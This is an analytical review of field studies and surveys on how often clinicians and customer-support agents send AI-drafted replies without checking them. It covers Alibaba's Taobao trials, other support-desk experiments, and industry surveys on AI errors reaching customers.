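One San Diego physician was enthusiastic about the drafts but worried about "inaccuracies that I may miss due to busy workload". Another used them most when covering for colleagues, because replies to less familiar patients needed less personal detail. Covering usually means extra work too, so if other clinicians follow this pattern, they use drafts most when they are least able to notice that one doesn't fit. Both comments come from a small survey, and neither physician's logs are available to confirm them.

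Stanford's figures suggest, by contrast, that clinicians with more messages tended to use drafts for a smaller share of them. The average clinician used 20% of the available drafts, but the average counts of drafts used and drafts available imply that clinicians as a whole used only about 14%. Only such a pattern can produce this gap, which also appears within each of the five professional groups that Garcia and colleagues list. The pattern fits the theory that busy people ignore drafts and rely on their own quick replies.

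However, a clinician who answers many messages over five weeks isn't necessarily rushed when answering any one of them. Clinicians with large inboxes may have developed shortcuts long before the drafts were introduced, or their patients may ask harder questions. The figures also measure only how often clinicians opened a draft, so these clinicians could have used fewer drafts and still checked each one less carefully.

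### From the inbox to the chat window

Live chat leaves agents much less time to check a draft. The Groningen physicians took about two and a half minutes per reply, and the New York staff took more than five. Clinicians can also leave a difficult message until the evening or decide it needs no answer. Taobao's agents send a message about every 24 seconds while the customer waits.

The low rates of use probably won't carry over to support agents. Length is a big reason to ignore a clinical draft. In Boston, an average reader would have needed 43 seconds to read a typical 169-word draft, while the doctors' own replies were only 34 words long. A chat draft of 20 or 60 words takes much less effort to consider. Support agents also get many routine questions, which makes their work more like that of the Stanford pharmacists, who used drafts three times as often as the physicians in their clinics.

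The very low rates of unedited sending are also weak evidence about chat software that lets agents send a draft with one click, as Alibaba's does. Epic's button opens the draft as a reply in progress, and Groningen's system deliberately prevented physicians from sending it straight to the patient. A clinician who wants to leave the text unchanged still has to open it before sending it, which gives them another chance to notice a mistake.

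Clinicians and support agents are more likely to be similar in the kinds of errors they miss, because these depend less on medicine than on how people read a finished text. Agents will probably reject a draft that greets the customer by the wrong name or answers a different question. They are less likely to notice when a draft leaves out a deadline, as the kettle draft does.

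## The Alibaba experiment: what agents did and what they said

Taobao's support agents can send an AI draft with one click while several customers wait. Alibaba recorded how often new agents did so in a randomised trial. Ni and colleagues analysed those records and looked at how use of the drafts changed with the number of chats an agent had open. Alibaba also surveyed its agents about when they follow the assistant, and their answers about busy periods appear to contradict the records.

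### A trial with new agents

The trial ran from January 23 to February 19, 2024, and covered 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job, most of whom had started four or five months earlier. They worked for Taobao itself, not for its sellers, and handled refunds, returns, exchanges, repairs and shipping fees. Alibaba gave the drafting assistant to 2,895 of them, chosen at random, and the other 3,045 worked without it. The data cover 2.56 million chats from the trial and the four weeks before it.

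The assistant worked only in the opening stage of a chat. According to Tuck School of Business' *How Gen AI Can Boost Customer Service*, the assistant analysed the customer's order data and previous contacts. It then wrote two short messages, one describing the apparent problem and one suggesting a solution. For example, it might give the status of an exchange and offer to speed it up.

An opening message that misidentifies the problem is less dangerous than the kettle draft, because the customer can object and the agent has most of the chat left to correct it. A wrong refund proposal could do as much harm as the kettle draft if nobody noticed it later in the chat.

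### Access and use

Agents with the assistant used its suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. The simplest way to measure its effect is to compare all the agents who had it, whether or not they used it, with all those who didn't. This gives the effect of access, which is what a company can expect from switching the assistant on.

A manager may also want to know the effect of using a suggestion. Comparing chats in which agents used one with chats in which they didn't would be misleading, because agents with poor customer ratings used the assistant more, and the assistant would get the blame for their poor ratings. Ni and colleagues avoid this by scaling up the effect of access. Access raised the average customer rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, and it raised the share of chats in which agents used a suggestion by 22.8 percentage points. An agent who went from using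 suggestions in none of their chats to using them in all would then gain

0.042 / 0.228 = 0.184 points.

This calculation is valid only if the assistant makes no difference to agents who ignore it. About 18% of the agents with access never used it, and their results did not change significantly. The calculation also assumes that the effect grows in proportion to use, which is harder to check because only 6% of agents used a suggestion in every chat.

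Here are the main results:

| Outcome | Average | Effect of access | Effect of full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | 7.9% shorter | 27.6% shorter |
| Length of chat | 466 seconds | 1.1% shorter | 4.1% shorter |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | 3.46 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Ratings of 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customers back with the same problem within three days | 38% | No change | No change |

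The gains from access were small. Agents identified the problem about three seconds sooner and finished the chat about five seconds sooner. Customers were a little happier but just as likely to come back.

Returns (retrials, in the study's terms) did not increase, which is reassuring because agents sent most of the suggestions they used without editing them. But the estimate for full use has a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points, so the study might not have detected an effect of one extra return in every 56 chats in which agents used the assistant. The three-day count would also miss the kettle customer, who comes back on the sixth day. An earlier version of the paper reports that a seven-day count, which would include that customer, gave a similar result.

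The higher ratings are weak evidence of whether the replies were right. Customers rated only about 15% of chats. Taobao also asks for the rating when the chat ends, so the kettle customer might well give the agent five stars before finding out that the promise was false.

Customers also contributed less when agents used the assistant. With full use, they sent 11% fewer pictures, wrote shorter messages and gave more brief replies such as "yes". Ni and colleagues see this as a lighter burden on customers, which it probably is, but it could also make errors harder to catch, because details the customer volunteers often show an agent that a draft doesn't fit. A customer who only has to confirm the assistant's diagnosis has less reason to mention that the kettle came from an independent seller.

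### Why the best agents got worse ratings

The averages conceal large differences between agents. Ni and colleagues divided the agents into fifths by their customer ratings before the trial and estimated the effect of access for each group:

| Agents by earlier rating | Chats in which they used a suggestion | Change in rating | Change in three-day returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | +0.81 | 0.0 points |
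| Second fifth | 25% | +0.19 | −0.1 points |
| Middle fifth | 22% | +0.08 | −0.2 points |
| Fourth fifth | 18% | −0.02 | −0.3 points |
| Highest fifth | 18% | −0.28 | +0.9 points |

The highest-rated agents were the only group whose ratings clearly fell, and the only one with a statistically significant change in returns.

Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, suggested in Tuck School of Business' account of an earlier version of the study that relying on the assistant's recommendations led top agents to worse solutions. Lu thought the recommendations were less sophisticated than what these agents would have written themselves.

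The 2026 version finds little support for over-reliance as the cause. Top agents used the assistant less than most, and they were no less selective about its suggestions than other agents. The timing of the harm also doesn't fit this explanation. With full use, the top group's rate of customers returning within three days rose by 4.1 percentage points, and 3.5 of those points came from customers who returned within ten minutes. A customer who was falsely promised a refund doesn't discover the problem that quickly, but one whose agent has gone quiet might give up and reconnect.

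Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how top agents moved between chats. They measured how long an agent was away from a chat by looking for gaps in which the agent messaged other customers. Full use of the assistant raised the top group's time away by about 27%, although this estimate is only borderline significant. It also made them about 9% slower to respond, mainly later in the chat, after the assistant had stopped making suggestions. The researchers present this disruption as the explanation that best fits the evidence, but acknowledge that they haven't definitively proved it.

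Some of the fall in ratings may not be due to the assistant. Each agent had about 37 ratings before the trial, and individual ratings vary so much that an agent's average could easily be 0.3 points too high or too low by luck. The top fifth contains more than its share of lucky agents, whose ratings tend to drop afterwards. A rough calculation suggests that the group's average would have fallen by about 0.15 points in the next four weeks even without the assistant. Among top agents with the assistant, it fell by 0.16, from 4.01 to 3.85.

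A comparison with equally high-rated agents who didn't have the assistant would remove this problem, but the published regressions appear to use one time trend for all agents rather than a separate one for each fifth. The results for the lowest-rated agents also suggest that luck is inflating the estimates. Full use is estimated to raise their ratings by 2.14 points, from 2.18 to 4.33, which is well above the best agents' ratings. Two suggested messages at the start of a chat are unlikely to have such a large effect. This objection applies less to the increases in returns and time away, because the researchers didn't sort agents by those measures.

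So the top agents' decline is poor evidence that people send bad drafts unchecked, though agents in every group could still have sent suggestions without checking them.

### Four unedited suggestions for every edited one

Agents with the assistant sent an unedited suggestion in 17.1% of their chats and an edited one in 4.4%, so when they used a suggestion, they left it unedited about 80% of the time. Clinicians in the live hospital inboxes, who received much longer drafts, rarely sent them unedited.

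Agents sent unedited suggestions steadily more often during the four weeks, while they sent edited ones about as often as before. Growing complacency would produce this pattern, but so would learning, because agents who come to know which suggestions are good have no reason to edit them. Some agents may have taken a couple of weeks to try the new button. The trial also ran through the Lunar New Year holiday on February 10, which may have changed the questions customers asked.

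To tell complacency from learning, a researcher would want to know whether agents became worse or better at rejecting unsuitable suggestions. Ni and colleagues don't report this week by week, but they do measure suitability for the trial as a whole. At the end of each chat, the agent records the type of problem, such as a refund or a repair. The researchers searched each suggestion for keywords like "refund" or "warranty" to infer what problem the assistant had identified, then checked whether it matched the agent's record.

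Agents used 22.8% of the suggestions that matched and 19.1% of those that didn't, so they were only about 16% less likely to use a mismatched suggestion. These figures and the overall rate of use imply that about two thirds of all suggestions matched, and that roughly 30% of the suggestions agents used were mismatched.

A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the customer got a wrong reply. About a quarter of the suggestions, such as offers of help or notes that the parcel had shipped, were too general to fit one of the five kinds of problem. The researchers counted these as mismatches unless it was the customer's first contact. They did the same with the 7% of suggestions that contained none of their keywords. Mismatches can also be harmless when the suggestion is specific. If a customer returns a coat and asks who pays the postage, a suggestion about the shipping fee is sensible even if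 the agent later records a refund.

A match can also be badly wrong. The kettle draft would count as a match under the researchers' method because it is about a refund and the agent would record the problem as a refund. The method can catch suggestions about the wrong subject, but not those that apply the wrong rule to the right subject.

Agents may have been even less selective than the 3.7-point gap suggests. An agent who has sent a suggestion about a refund may be more likely to choose "refund" from the list at the end, which would create a match after the fact.

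There is some sign that better agents were choosier. A mismatch reduced use of a suggestion by 4.2 percentage points among the highest-rated fifth of agents and 3.4 among the lowest. Ni and colleagues consider these drops too similar to show that top agents detect errors better. But the difference is larger relative to how often each group used the assistant. A mismatch made top agents about 21% less likely to use a suggestion, compared with 8% for the lowest-rated agents, who used the assistant most and used 37% of the suggestions that didn't match.

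### What an agent can check in seven seconds

Ni and colleagues also measured how long agents took to use or reject a suggestion. The average ranged from 6.1 to 7.7 seconds across the five groups. Agents made two or three mouse clicks on average.

At Brysbaert's average reading speed, a person reads about 24 words of English in six seconds and about 32 in eight. The assistant wrote in Chinese, so the conversion is rough. In the researchers' made-up example chat, the agent opens by mentioning a faulty dress, saying that the refund process has begun and offering to follow it up. This opening is 34 words long in English translation, and an average reader would need almost nine seconds to read it. Most agents could therefore have read most of a suggestion like this, especially if they had seen many similar ones. The averages give no reason to think that agents generally sent suggestions unread.

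Taobao's sidebar shows order details beside the chat, so an agent who read the suggestion quickly might have had a second or two left to confirm that the customer had bought a dress. They could hardly also have opened a policy article, found the relevant paragraph and compared it with the order. A full check of the kettle draft would take about forty seconds. Agents also made only two or three clicks, one of which may have sent the suggestion, so they had few left for opening other screens.

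The agent may have done some of this work before the suggestion appeared, for instance by reading the order while the customer was typing, or could do it afterwards. The chats lasted almost eight minutes on average, and Ni and colleagues note that agents may need to contact the seller or get approval for a solution. An agent might reasonably send the assistant's opening message after a glance, then check the facts before promising anything more.

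Averages can also mislead. If an agent spends two seconds on each of eight suggestions and 27 seconds on each of two others, the average is seven seconds, even though the agent barely looked at most of them. The agent may be wisely saving effort for refunds, or may only have paused because another customer interrupted. To tell which, a researcher would need the individual times for the suggestions agents sent, grouped by the kind of promise each contained.

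The decision times cast some doubt on whether top agents often verify suggestions before using them, as Ni and colleagues infer from the survey. About half of the 35 top-ranked agents who wrote comments raised concerns about accuracy. But in the trial, the highest-rated agents decided slightly faster than the lowest-rated agents (6.4 seconds versus 7.7), and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. Top agents may need less time because they know what to look for. They may also distrust the assistant and ignore it more often without checking its suggestions.

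### What agents said about peak hours

Five months after the trial, Alibaba sent agents an anonymous online survey about the assistant and got 834 valid responses. One question asked under what conditions they tended to follow its suggestions. The percentages add up to more than 100, so agents could evidently choose more than one answer:

| Condition | Agents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Peak hours or high workload | 66.9% |
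| Complex cases that require a review of the customer's history | 52.4% |
| Simple cases | 28.2% |
| Light workload | 8.8% |

Agents were more than seven times as likely to choose peak hours as quiet ones. The cost-benefit theory predicts this if sending a suggestion is quicker than writing a reply.

The answer about complex cases is more worrying in some ways. An agent who reviews a long customer history might notice that a colleague has already sent a replacement or that the customer missed a deadline. An agent who follows the assistant to avoid reading the history is showing automation bias. But agents may also use the assistant's summary to decide what to look up, and the survey had no question to distinguish the two.

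The trial records suggest the opposite. Ni and colleagues compared chats handled by the same agent, allowing for the date, the kind of problem and whether it was the customer's first contact. For each additional chat the agent already had open, the chance that they used a suggestion fell by 0.6 percentage points. An agent with four open chats would be about 1.8 points less likely to use a suggestion than with one. That drop is small compared with the average of 21.5%, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

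Differences between agents were much larger. Agents used suggestions about 11 percentage points less during the trial for each additional chat they typically had open before it. Use was also lower on days with more chats. It averaged 28.7% when each agent's day counted equally and 21.5% when each chat did, the same kind of gap as among the Stanford clinicians. As with the clinicians, these comparisons don't separate busy periods from busy people.

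### Can both be right?

The number of chats an agent has open doesn't fully measure how busy a peak hour is. If Taobao limits that number, an agent might have two chats open in a quiet hour and three at the peak. Based on the records, we would expect slightly less use at the peak. But the agent also gets no break between customers then, may be tired, and may know that hundreds of people are waiting. The analysis also controlled for the date, so it can't detect any increase in use that affected all agents on an unusually busy day.

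The way Taobao's agents are paid gives them more reason to hurry at peak times. They earn an amount per chat, multiplied by a quality bonus, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of Alibaba's later trial of supervised autonomous AI. In a quiet hour, an agent who finishes early may just wait for the next customer. When there is a queue, they can start another paid chat immediately, so saving time is worth more. The quality bonus gives them a reason to take care, but a promise that turns out to be false a week later might never affect it.

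The habits reported in the survey may also differ from those in the trial. By the time of the survey, around July, the assistant had been available to all agents for about five months, and use had already been rising during the trial. China's big June sales had recently ended, so a rush would have been fresh in the agents' minds. Some respondents also weren't in the trial, although Alibaba described the survey as covering agents from it. In the survey, 19.1% said they had worked there for more than two years, which is impossible for someone who had been there less than a year when the trial began.

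It is less clear that agents know their own habits. An agent who feels grateful for the assistant during a rush will remember using it then, even if they used it just as often on a slow afternoon. The survey question offered high and low workload but no option for "it makes no difference", so agents who had never thought about it had to choose one, both or neither. The records are much better evidence than the survey about the number of open chats, but only the survey gives direct evidence about peak hours, and that evidence is weak.

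The reported decline also combines edited and unedited suggestions, and Ni and colleagues don't report unedited sending by workload. Editing takes time, so busy agents might do less of it. If each additional open chat lowered edited use by one percentage point and raised unedited use by 0.4 points, total use would still fall by the reported 0.6 points, even though agents were sending more suggestions unedited.

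Customers could also receive more unchecked replies even if agents use suggestions less often. Suppose an agent with one open chat uses suggestions in 22.5% of chats and checks half of them. With four open, the agent uses them in 20.7% of chats but checks only a third. Use has fallen by 1.8 points, in line with the records, but the share of chats with an unchecked suggestion has risen from about 11% to 14%.

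The decline may not be a response to workload. Agents who use suggestions finish their chats slightly sooner, so they tend to have fewer open, which could explain part of such a small effect. Agents with several open chats might also reach a new one after the customer has explained the problem in detail, when a suggested diagnosis is less useful.

The trial therefore slightly supports the theory that busy agents ignore drafts, and gives no support to the idea that agents rely on the assistant more as they take on more chats. It doesn't show whether busy agents are less careful when checking the drafts they do use.

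Alibaba may already have the data to find out whether agents check drafts less often when they are busy. According to Wang and colleagues, its activity logs from the later trial record when agents click, type and view order histories. If the logs from the drafting trial are as detailed, a researcher could count how often agents opened the order history before sending a suggestion, then compare peak hours with quiet ones.

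## Other field studies of support agents working with AI

The Alibaba trial lasted four weeks, which was too short to show whether agents who sent more drafts unedited were growing careless or learning which drafts to trust. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) covers a longer period of agents using a drafting assistant, at a large American company that sells business software to small firms. The data include 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, and three million chats. The chats are technical and last about 40 minutes, and half of them concern payroll, taxes or account access.

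The assistant, an early one built on OpenAI's GPT-3, proposed replies and linked to the company's technical documents, but made no suggestions on topics for which it had too little training data. The company introduced it mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, a few agents at a time, because only two people ran the training sessions. The researchers could therefore compare each agent's progress with that of colleagues still waiting for the assistant. Managers chose the order, so the rollout wasn't randomised, but a small pilot that assigned the assistant at random had similar effects on productivity.

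### Faster agents with more to do

With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. (The often-quoted figures of 14% and 34% come from an earlier version of the paper, published in 2023.)

The assistant also seems to have made agents busier. Chats became 8.5% shorter, which would let an agent fit in about 9% more of them, but agents actually handled about 15% more per hour. Multiplying chats per hour by their length gives the average number an agent had open:

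- before: 2.4 × 43 / 60 = 1.72 chats;
- after: 2.77 × 39.3 / 60 = 1.81 chats.

Agents therefore either had more chats open at once or spent less time with no chats open. If divided attention stops agents from checking drafts, a drafting assistant can make checking less likely by increasing the number of chats they handle at once.

The company's pay scheme encouraged speed too. Managers estimated that 20% to 40% of an agent's pay came from bonuses for meeting targets, such as chats per hour or the share of issues resolved. They also warned that companies commonly raise the targets when too many agents meet them. A faster pace becomes the standard in the same way in Oliva and Sterman's corner-cutting model.

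Among the most skilled agents, customer satisfaction and the share of issues resolved both fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the AI's suggestions may have distracted these agents or led them to accept an adequate reply instead of working out a better one. As at Taobao, some of the fall could be because some agents ranked at the top partly through luck that didn't last. The researchers checked for this and found that the top agents kept resolving more issues per hour. But they didn't check the two measures that fell, so luck could still explain part of the decline.

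### Did agents learn or copy?

Agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average. The company counted a suggestion as followed if the agent copied it or typed something very similar, so it could count one as followed when an agent typed "Happy to help!" without looking at the panel. The 38% is not comparable with Alibaba's figures, and it gives little idea of how many drafts agents sent unread.

Agents followed more of the AI's suggestions over time, especially those who had followed the fewest at first. The lowest third began below 20% and increased their rate by more than half within five months. Agents with over a year's experience started at 30%, compared with 37% for newcomers, but caught up. The most skilled agents increased their use as quickly as everyone else, although they gained little speed and their quality slipped. The paper acknowledges that this could be over-reliance. To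 establish that, someone would have to show that the top agents' bad chats were the ones in which they had followed a poor suggestion.

Productivity rose by nearly 25% among the agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month and by 10% among those who followed the fewest. The assistant saved 15% of the time on problems an agent rarely handled and 10% on the agent's most common ones. However, agents are also least likely to recognise a wrong answer when they rarely handle the problem.

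Outages of the assistant tested whether agents had learned anything from it. Agents who had only been copying its suggestions should have returned to their old speed when the suggestions stopped. On September 10, 2020, for example, an engineer's load test crashed the system, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%. During major outages like this one, agents' chats were still 15% to 25% shorter than before they had the assistant.

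During outages, agents who had had the assistant for a month were only slightly faster than before they got it, and the gain was larger after three months. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start kept their gains during outages, while those who had mostly ignored them were no faster than before. This is good evidence that the first group had learned something, perhaps better questions to ask or better ways to phrase an answer.

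The size of the gain during outages is less certain. Chats were only 10% to 15% shorter when the assistant was working, and agents are unlikely to have worked faster without it. Outages were rare and may have coincided with easier questions. The researchers also knew only how long each chat lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem, so the outages show that agents had become faster but not that their answers were right.

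Agents can learn good phrasing from a hundred AI drafts and still send the next one unread. An outage of the AI assistant shows what agents can do without drafts, but not how carefully they check the drafts they get. Agents can also learn mistakes from drafts. Someone who has sent the wrong refund rule fifty times may well type it from memory when the assistant is down.

### Customers who took agents for bots

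Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas ran a randomised experiment at an American company that delivers prepared meals, and published it in *Management Science* in 2026. The experiment covered 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations over a year. Agents got a drafting assistant on different, randomly chosen dates, and by the end all of them had it. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises the results.

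Agents replied 22% faster with the assistant. They also sent more messages, and their messages expressed more empathy and contained more information and solutions. Customers' last messages were more positive than when agents had no assistant. New agents gained the most, with response times falling by an estimated 70% for an agent on their first day.

The assistant was less helpful when the company had already failed the customer. One customer had repeatedly received the wrong meals. The assistant could use company data to trace the problem to a new fulfilment centre, and the customer was offered credits. The customer replied that this was "not a solution" and asked what the company would do about the cause.

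The Institute's summary says that sentiment barely improved in repeat complaints. But the regression in Zhang and Narayandas's *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* implies an improvement of about 0.26 points for repeat complaints and 0.41 for cancellations, on a scale with a maximum of 2. The estimate for repeat complaints is imprecise, and the difference between it and the estimate for the mixed category of other enquiries could easily be due to chance. The assistant probably helps less with repeat complaints, but the experiment doesn't establish by how much.

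Many customers dealt with a chatbot before reaching an agent. If the chatbot had failed them, a very quick reply from the agent made them suspect that they were still talking to a machine, and slower replies improved their sentiment. Keeping these customers waiting for twenty seconds while an agent looks up an order may therefore do no harm, although the experiment did not test whether agents used the extra time to check anything.

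*Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, a 2025 conference paper by Zhang and Narayandas, almost certainly covers the same experiment as the *Management Science* study. Both describe a meal-delivery firm called "Company X", an assistant from a vendor called L.ai, and a first group of agents who got it on January 18, 2021. The conference paper adds a new outcome, the agents' own mood, which they reported at the end of each day.

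Agents who worked only in chat were happier when they used the assistant. Those who also answered phone calls or emails became less happy when they worked without it, perhaps because they knew an easier way to work. The assistant also made agents less likely to describe themselves as very happy. Zhang and Narayandas suggest that agents lose some satisfaction if helping people turns into "a mere clicking exercise". They didn't measure clicking, but an agent who feels that way has less reason to take care over the replies they send.

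### Later in the day

The appendices to the *Management Science* study contain one of the few direct findings on workload and unedited replies. A suggestion counted as used only if the agent's next message included it word for word. The share of suggestions used rose by about 0.054 percentage points for each conversation the agent had already handled that day. At that rate, an agent would be about two percentage points more likely to use a suggestion in the fortieth conversation than in the first. The study proposes fatigue as the explanation.

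This contrasts with Ni and colleagues' finding that Taobao agents used suggestions slightly less when they had more chats open. Both findings could be true, since an agent handling four chats may have no time to look at the suggestions, while a tired agent may welcome anything that saves typing.

But the rise could have causes other than fatigue. The analysis compares an agent's conversations across different days as well as within one day, so a high conversation count can mean a late hour or a busy day. Heavy use of suggestions could also produce the high count, because agents who use more suggestions finish sooner and can take more conversations. Easy questions could increase both the count and the use of suggestions, because they make for short chats and suit ready-made replies. The analysis only partly accounts for this by controlling for the customer's purpose. Many of the suggestions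 are also phrases such as "How can I help you?", which a tired agent can send unedited without risk.

Heavy workloads can harm service even without AI. *When more is less*, a 2018 study by Goes, Ilk, Lin and Zhao, examined multitasking in online support. Wang and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that handling several chats at once can increase the number of customers served, but can also lengthen delays and lower quality. They also cite work by Altman and others showing that customers' negative emotions add to an agent's load, so three angry customers may be more demanding than four calm ones. If a desk with a drafting assistant makes more mistakes during a rush, the workload may therefore be partly responsible. To tell how much unchecked drafts contribute, its manager would need to know how much quality falls under the same pressure among agents who write their own replies.

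### Supervising an AI system instead of approving drafts

In August 2024, six months after the drafting trial, Alibaba tested a system that answered some Taobao customers by itself. Wang and colleagues studied 647 workers over 17 days. The company randomly chose 302 of them to supervise the system in standardised cases while handling all their other chats themselves, and the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The standardised cases made up about 6% of the 680,676 chats in the data.

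A drafted reply isn't sent until the agent clicks, but an autonomous system's messages go straight to the customer even if the supervisor does nothing. When a busy agent ignores a draft, the customer's wait is a reminder to act, but a supervisor who ignores a chat gets no such reminder because the conversation continues.

Agents and supervisors also typically make different mistakes. An agent who sends the kettle draft makes a commission error, while a supervisor who lets the system promise the same refund makes an omission error. By the time the supervisor notices, the customer has probably read the promise. The supervisor then has to take back the refund, which an agent could have avoided by correcting the draft before sending it.

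At Alibaba, an algorithm also monitored the chats and handed them to the supervising worker when a request was beyond the AI's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. Workers could also take over earlier. They did so in 1,362 chats, while the algorithm triggered 5,833 takeovers, or about four in five. The workers weren't necessarily inattentive, since the algorithm may have been quicker. But the students in Skitka's flight experiment missed events when their monitoring aid gave no alert, and supervisors could come to depend on an algorithm in the same way. The kettle promise might not trigger an alert from Alibaba's algorithm, because the request is routine and the customer is delighted.

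Supervised chats were about 15% shorter than comparable chats in the control group, but their ratings were 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who returned with the same problem within seven days did not clearly change. Ratings of the workers' other chats rose by 0.09 points. Workers switched away from these other chats less often and spent about six seconds less away from each, so they seem to have given these chats some of the attention that the system had freed.

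### Taking over from an upset customer

The effect on supervised chats depended heavily on whether someone took over and why. Wang and colleagues matched each supervised chat with a similar one that a worker in the control group had handled alone. These are the differences, with the study's logarithmic estimates of length converted into ordinary percentages:

| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Returns within seven days | Rating |
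|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm found a request the system couldn't handle | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm detected an upset or doubtful customer | 9% | 50% longer | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker chose to take over | 12% | 10% longer | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | −0.86 |

Workers could rescue a chat that was beyond the system's abilities, although this took longer. They were much less successful once the customer was upset. When no worker took over, customers were no more likely to contact support again, but they gave much lower ratings. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to how the system communicated rather than to worse solutions.

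Workers also put less effort into the chats with upset customers. After taking over, they sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 when the problem was technical. A language model rated their messages as showing fewer attempts to gather information or offer solutions, and less initiative, but about the same empathy. Wang and colleagues think workers hold back when a chat seems beyond saving. The algorithm usually detected frustration late in the conversation, after several fruitless exchanges.

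The figures probably overstate how badly these takeovers went. The matching accounted for factors such as the customer's history and the kind of problem, but couldn't select control customers who would have become equally angry. Some of the upset customers would have given a human a low rating too. Workers who joined late may also have had fewer questions left to ask, which could explain the drop in effort.

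Pay could have weakened supervision in general. Workers earned a quality bonus on their ordinary chats, but the study describes pay for the standardised cases as depending only on how many they handled, so they had little to gain by watching closely. However, the pay scheme was the same whether or not the customer was upset, so it can't explain why workers made less effort with upset customers.

The most useful lesson for agents with drafting assistants is that reading a draft before sending it can prevent a misunderstanding that would annoy the customer. If the agent sends the draft unread, they may have to deal with that misunderstanding several messages later, when the customer is less patient and the agent, if Taobao's workers are typical, is less inclined to try.

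### A broken rule can earn five stars

These studies mostly judge service by speed, customers' reactions and whether the problem seems to be solved. A policy breach can improve all of these measures. Suppose an agent sends a draft that waives a $30 fee, which only a supervisor may do. The chat is short, and the customer is pleased and has no reason to come back. A colleague who checks the policy and correctly refuses will have a longer chat and probably a lower rating, and the customer may return the next day to try another agent. A company using these measures would rate the first agent higher.

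False information that harms the customer can also go unnoticed for a long time. Many of the software company's customers asked about payroll and taxes. A business owner who gets a confident but wrong answer about a payroll tax may thank the agent and close the chat, which then counts as resolved. The owner may learn of the mistake only months later, in a letter from the tax authority. Even the seven-day count of returning customers in Wang and colleagues' study is too short to capture an error like that.

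None of these field studies reports an audit of whether agents compared the drafts they sent with the customer's case and the relevant policy. Zhang and Narayandas had the text of the messages and used a language model to label each one. The labels record whether a message expressed empathy, gave information or offered a solution, but not whether the information was true.

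## Surveys, reported incidents and legal responsibility

Without an audit of agents' replies, researchers can still survey the agents or collect mistakes that became public. Surveys about unchecked AI text are now common, but most cover office work in general. Public mistakes are much rarer, and people outside the company often can't tell whether a person sent the message.

### Office workers on unchecked AI work

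The most relevant figures come from Australia, where the polling company YouGov surveyed more than 1,000 working professionals, along with 200 senior decision-makers at organisations that had at least 20 employees and used generative AI. Figma, which sells design software, paid for the survey. Dynamic Business' *A simple checklist for catching AI slop before it reaches your customers* reported the results in November 2026. Of the professionals, 27% said their organisation passes AI-generated work to customers and internal stakeholders without checking it, as did 28% of the decision-makers.

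The people surveyed were individuals describing their employers, and several could work for the same one, so their answers don't quite support the article's summary that more than a quarter of businesses admit that unchecked work goes to customers. The article also doesn't print the question. If it covered customers and colleagues together, someone whose team circulates unread meeting notes could have said yes. The 28% of decision-makers is about 56 people, with a margin of error of around six percentage points.

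These people seem to see some point in checking. About nine in ten in both groups agreed that human judgement is the foundation of customers' trust, and 59% of the decision-makers said fixing AI output had become one of the most time-consuming parts of their job.

The University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) asked Australian employees about their own conduct and got a much higher figure. 57% said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy, and 59% said they had made mistakes because of AI. The 57% is presumably a share of employees who use AI, since Melbourne Business School reports from the same survey that only 49% of employees intentionally use it at work. The 57% doesn't conflict with Figma's 27%, because an employee can rely on an unchecked summary that no customer sees.

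### How 62% grew

The most widely repeated figure comes from finance. Macabacus, which sells software for producing and checking financial documents, published it in September 2026 in a press release, *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client*. InvestmentNews covered it the next day in Randall's *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (2026). Macabacus also used the figure to announce a new product that checks slide decks for errors. The claim became stronger along the way:

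| Where it appeared | What 62% stands for |
|---|---|
| Findings in the press release | Respondents who believe an AI error reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year |
| Headline of the press release | Professionals who say an AI error has reached a client |
| Headline of Randall's article | "Most finance firms", which have sent clients an error |
| Macabacus' product announcement | Teams that report having shipped an error to clients |

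Only the first row describes what people answered, and most of those who reported an error were guessing. According to the press release, 46% of respondents said an error had "probably" gone out without anyone catching it, which leaves 16% who presumably knew of one. Randall treats the 46% as a share of the 62%, which would leave about 33%, but also reports that 38% were confident there had been no error. Since 46, 16 and 38 add up to 100, the press release is probably right. Macabacus says it surveyed its 75,000 users but doesn't say how many replied.

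The survey measures errors that reached clients, and checkers may have missed many of them. Randall reports that 85% of respondents spend at least half an hour checking AI-generated material before it goes to a client. If bankers miss errors in half an hour, even a conscientious agent with 24 seconds per message will miss some.

In a survey by Workiva, which sells software for corporate reporting, 26% of executives said that internal audits had found AI errors which had already reached investors, other outsiders or the company's board, according to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*. Yet 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output that goes into annual reports without human review.

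All three sponsors sell something that the results make more attractive. That doesn't make the numbers false, but it helps explain why the sponsors ask whether a problem exists and not how large it is. In Figma's 27%, a company that sends one newsletter a month without reading it counts the same as a company whose agents send every reply without reading it.

Self-reports can also understate or overstate the problem. People are reluctant to admit that they skip checks, and they can't report errors that nobody noticed, but they may be quick to believe the worst of their colleagues. The surveys show that many workers know unchecked AI text leaves their organisation, but not how much of it does.

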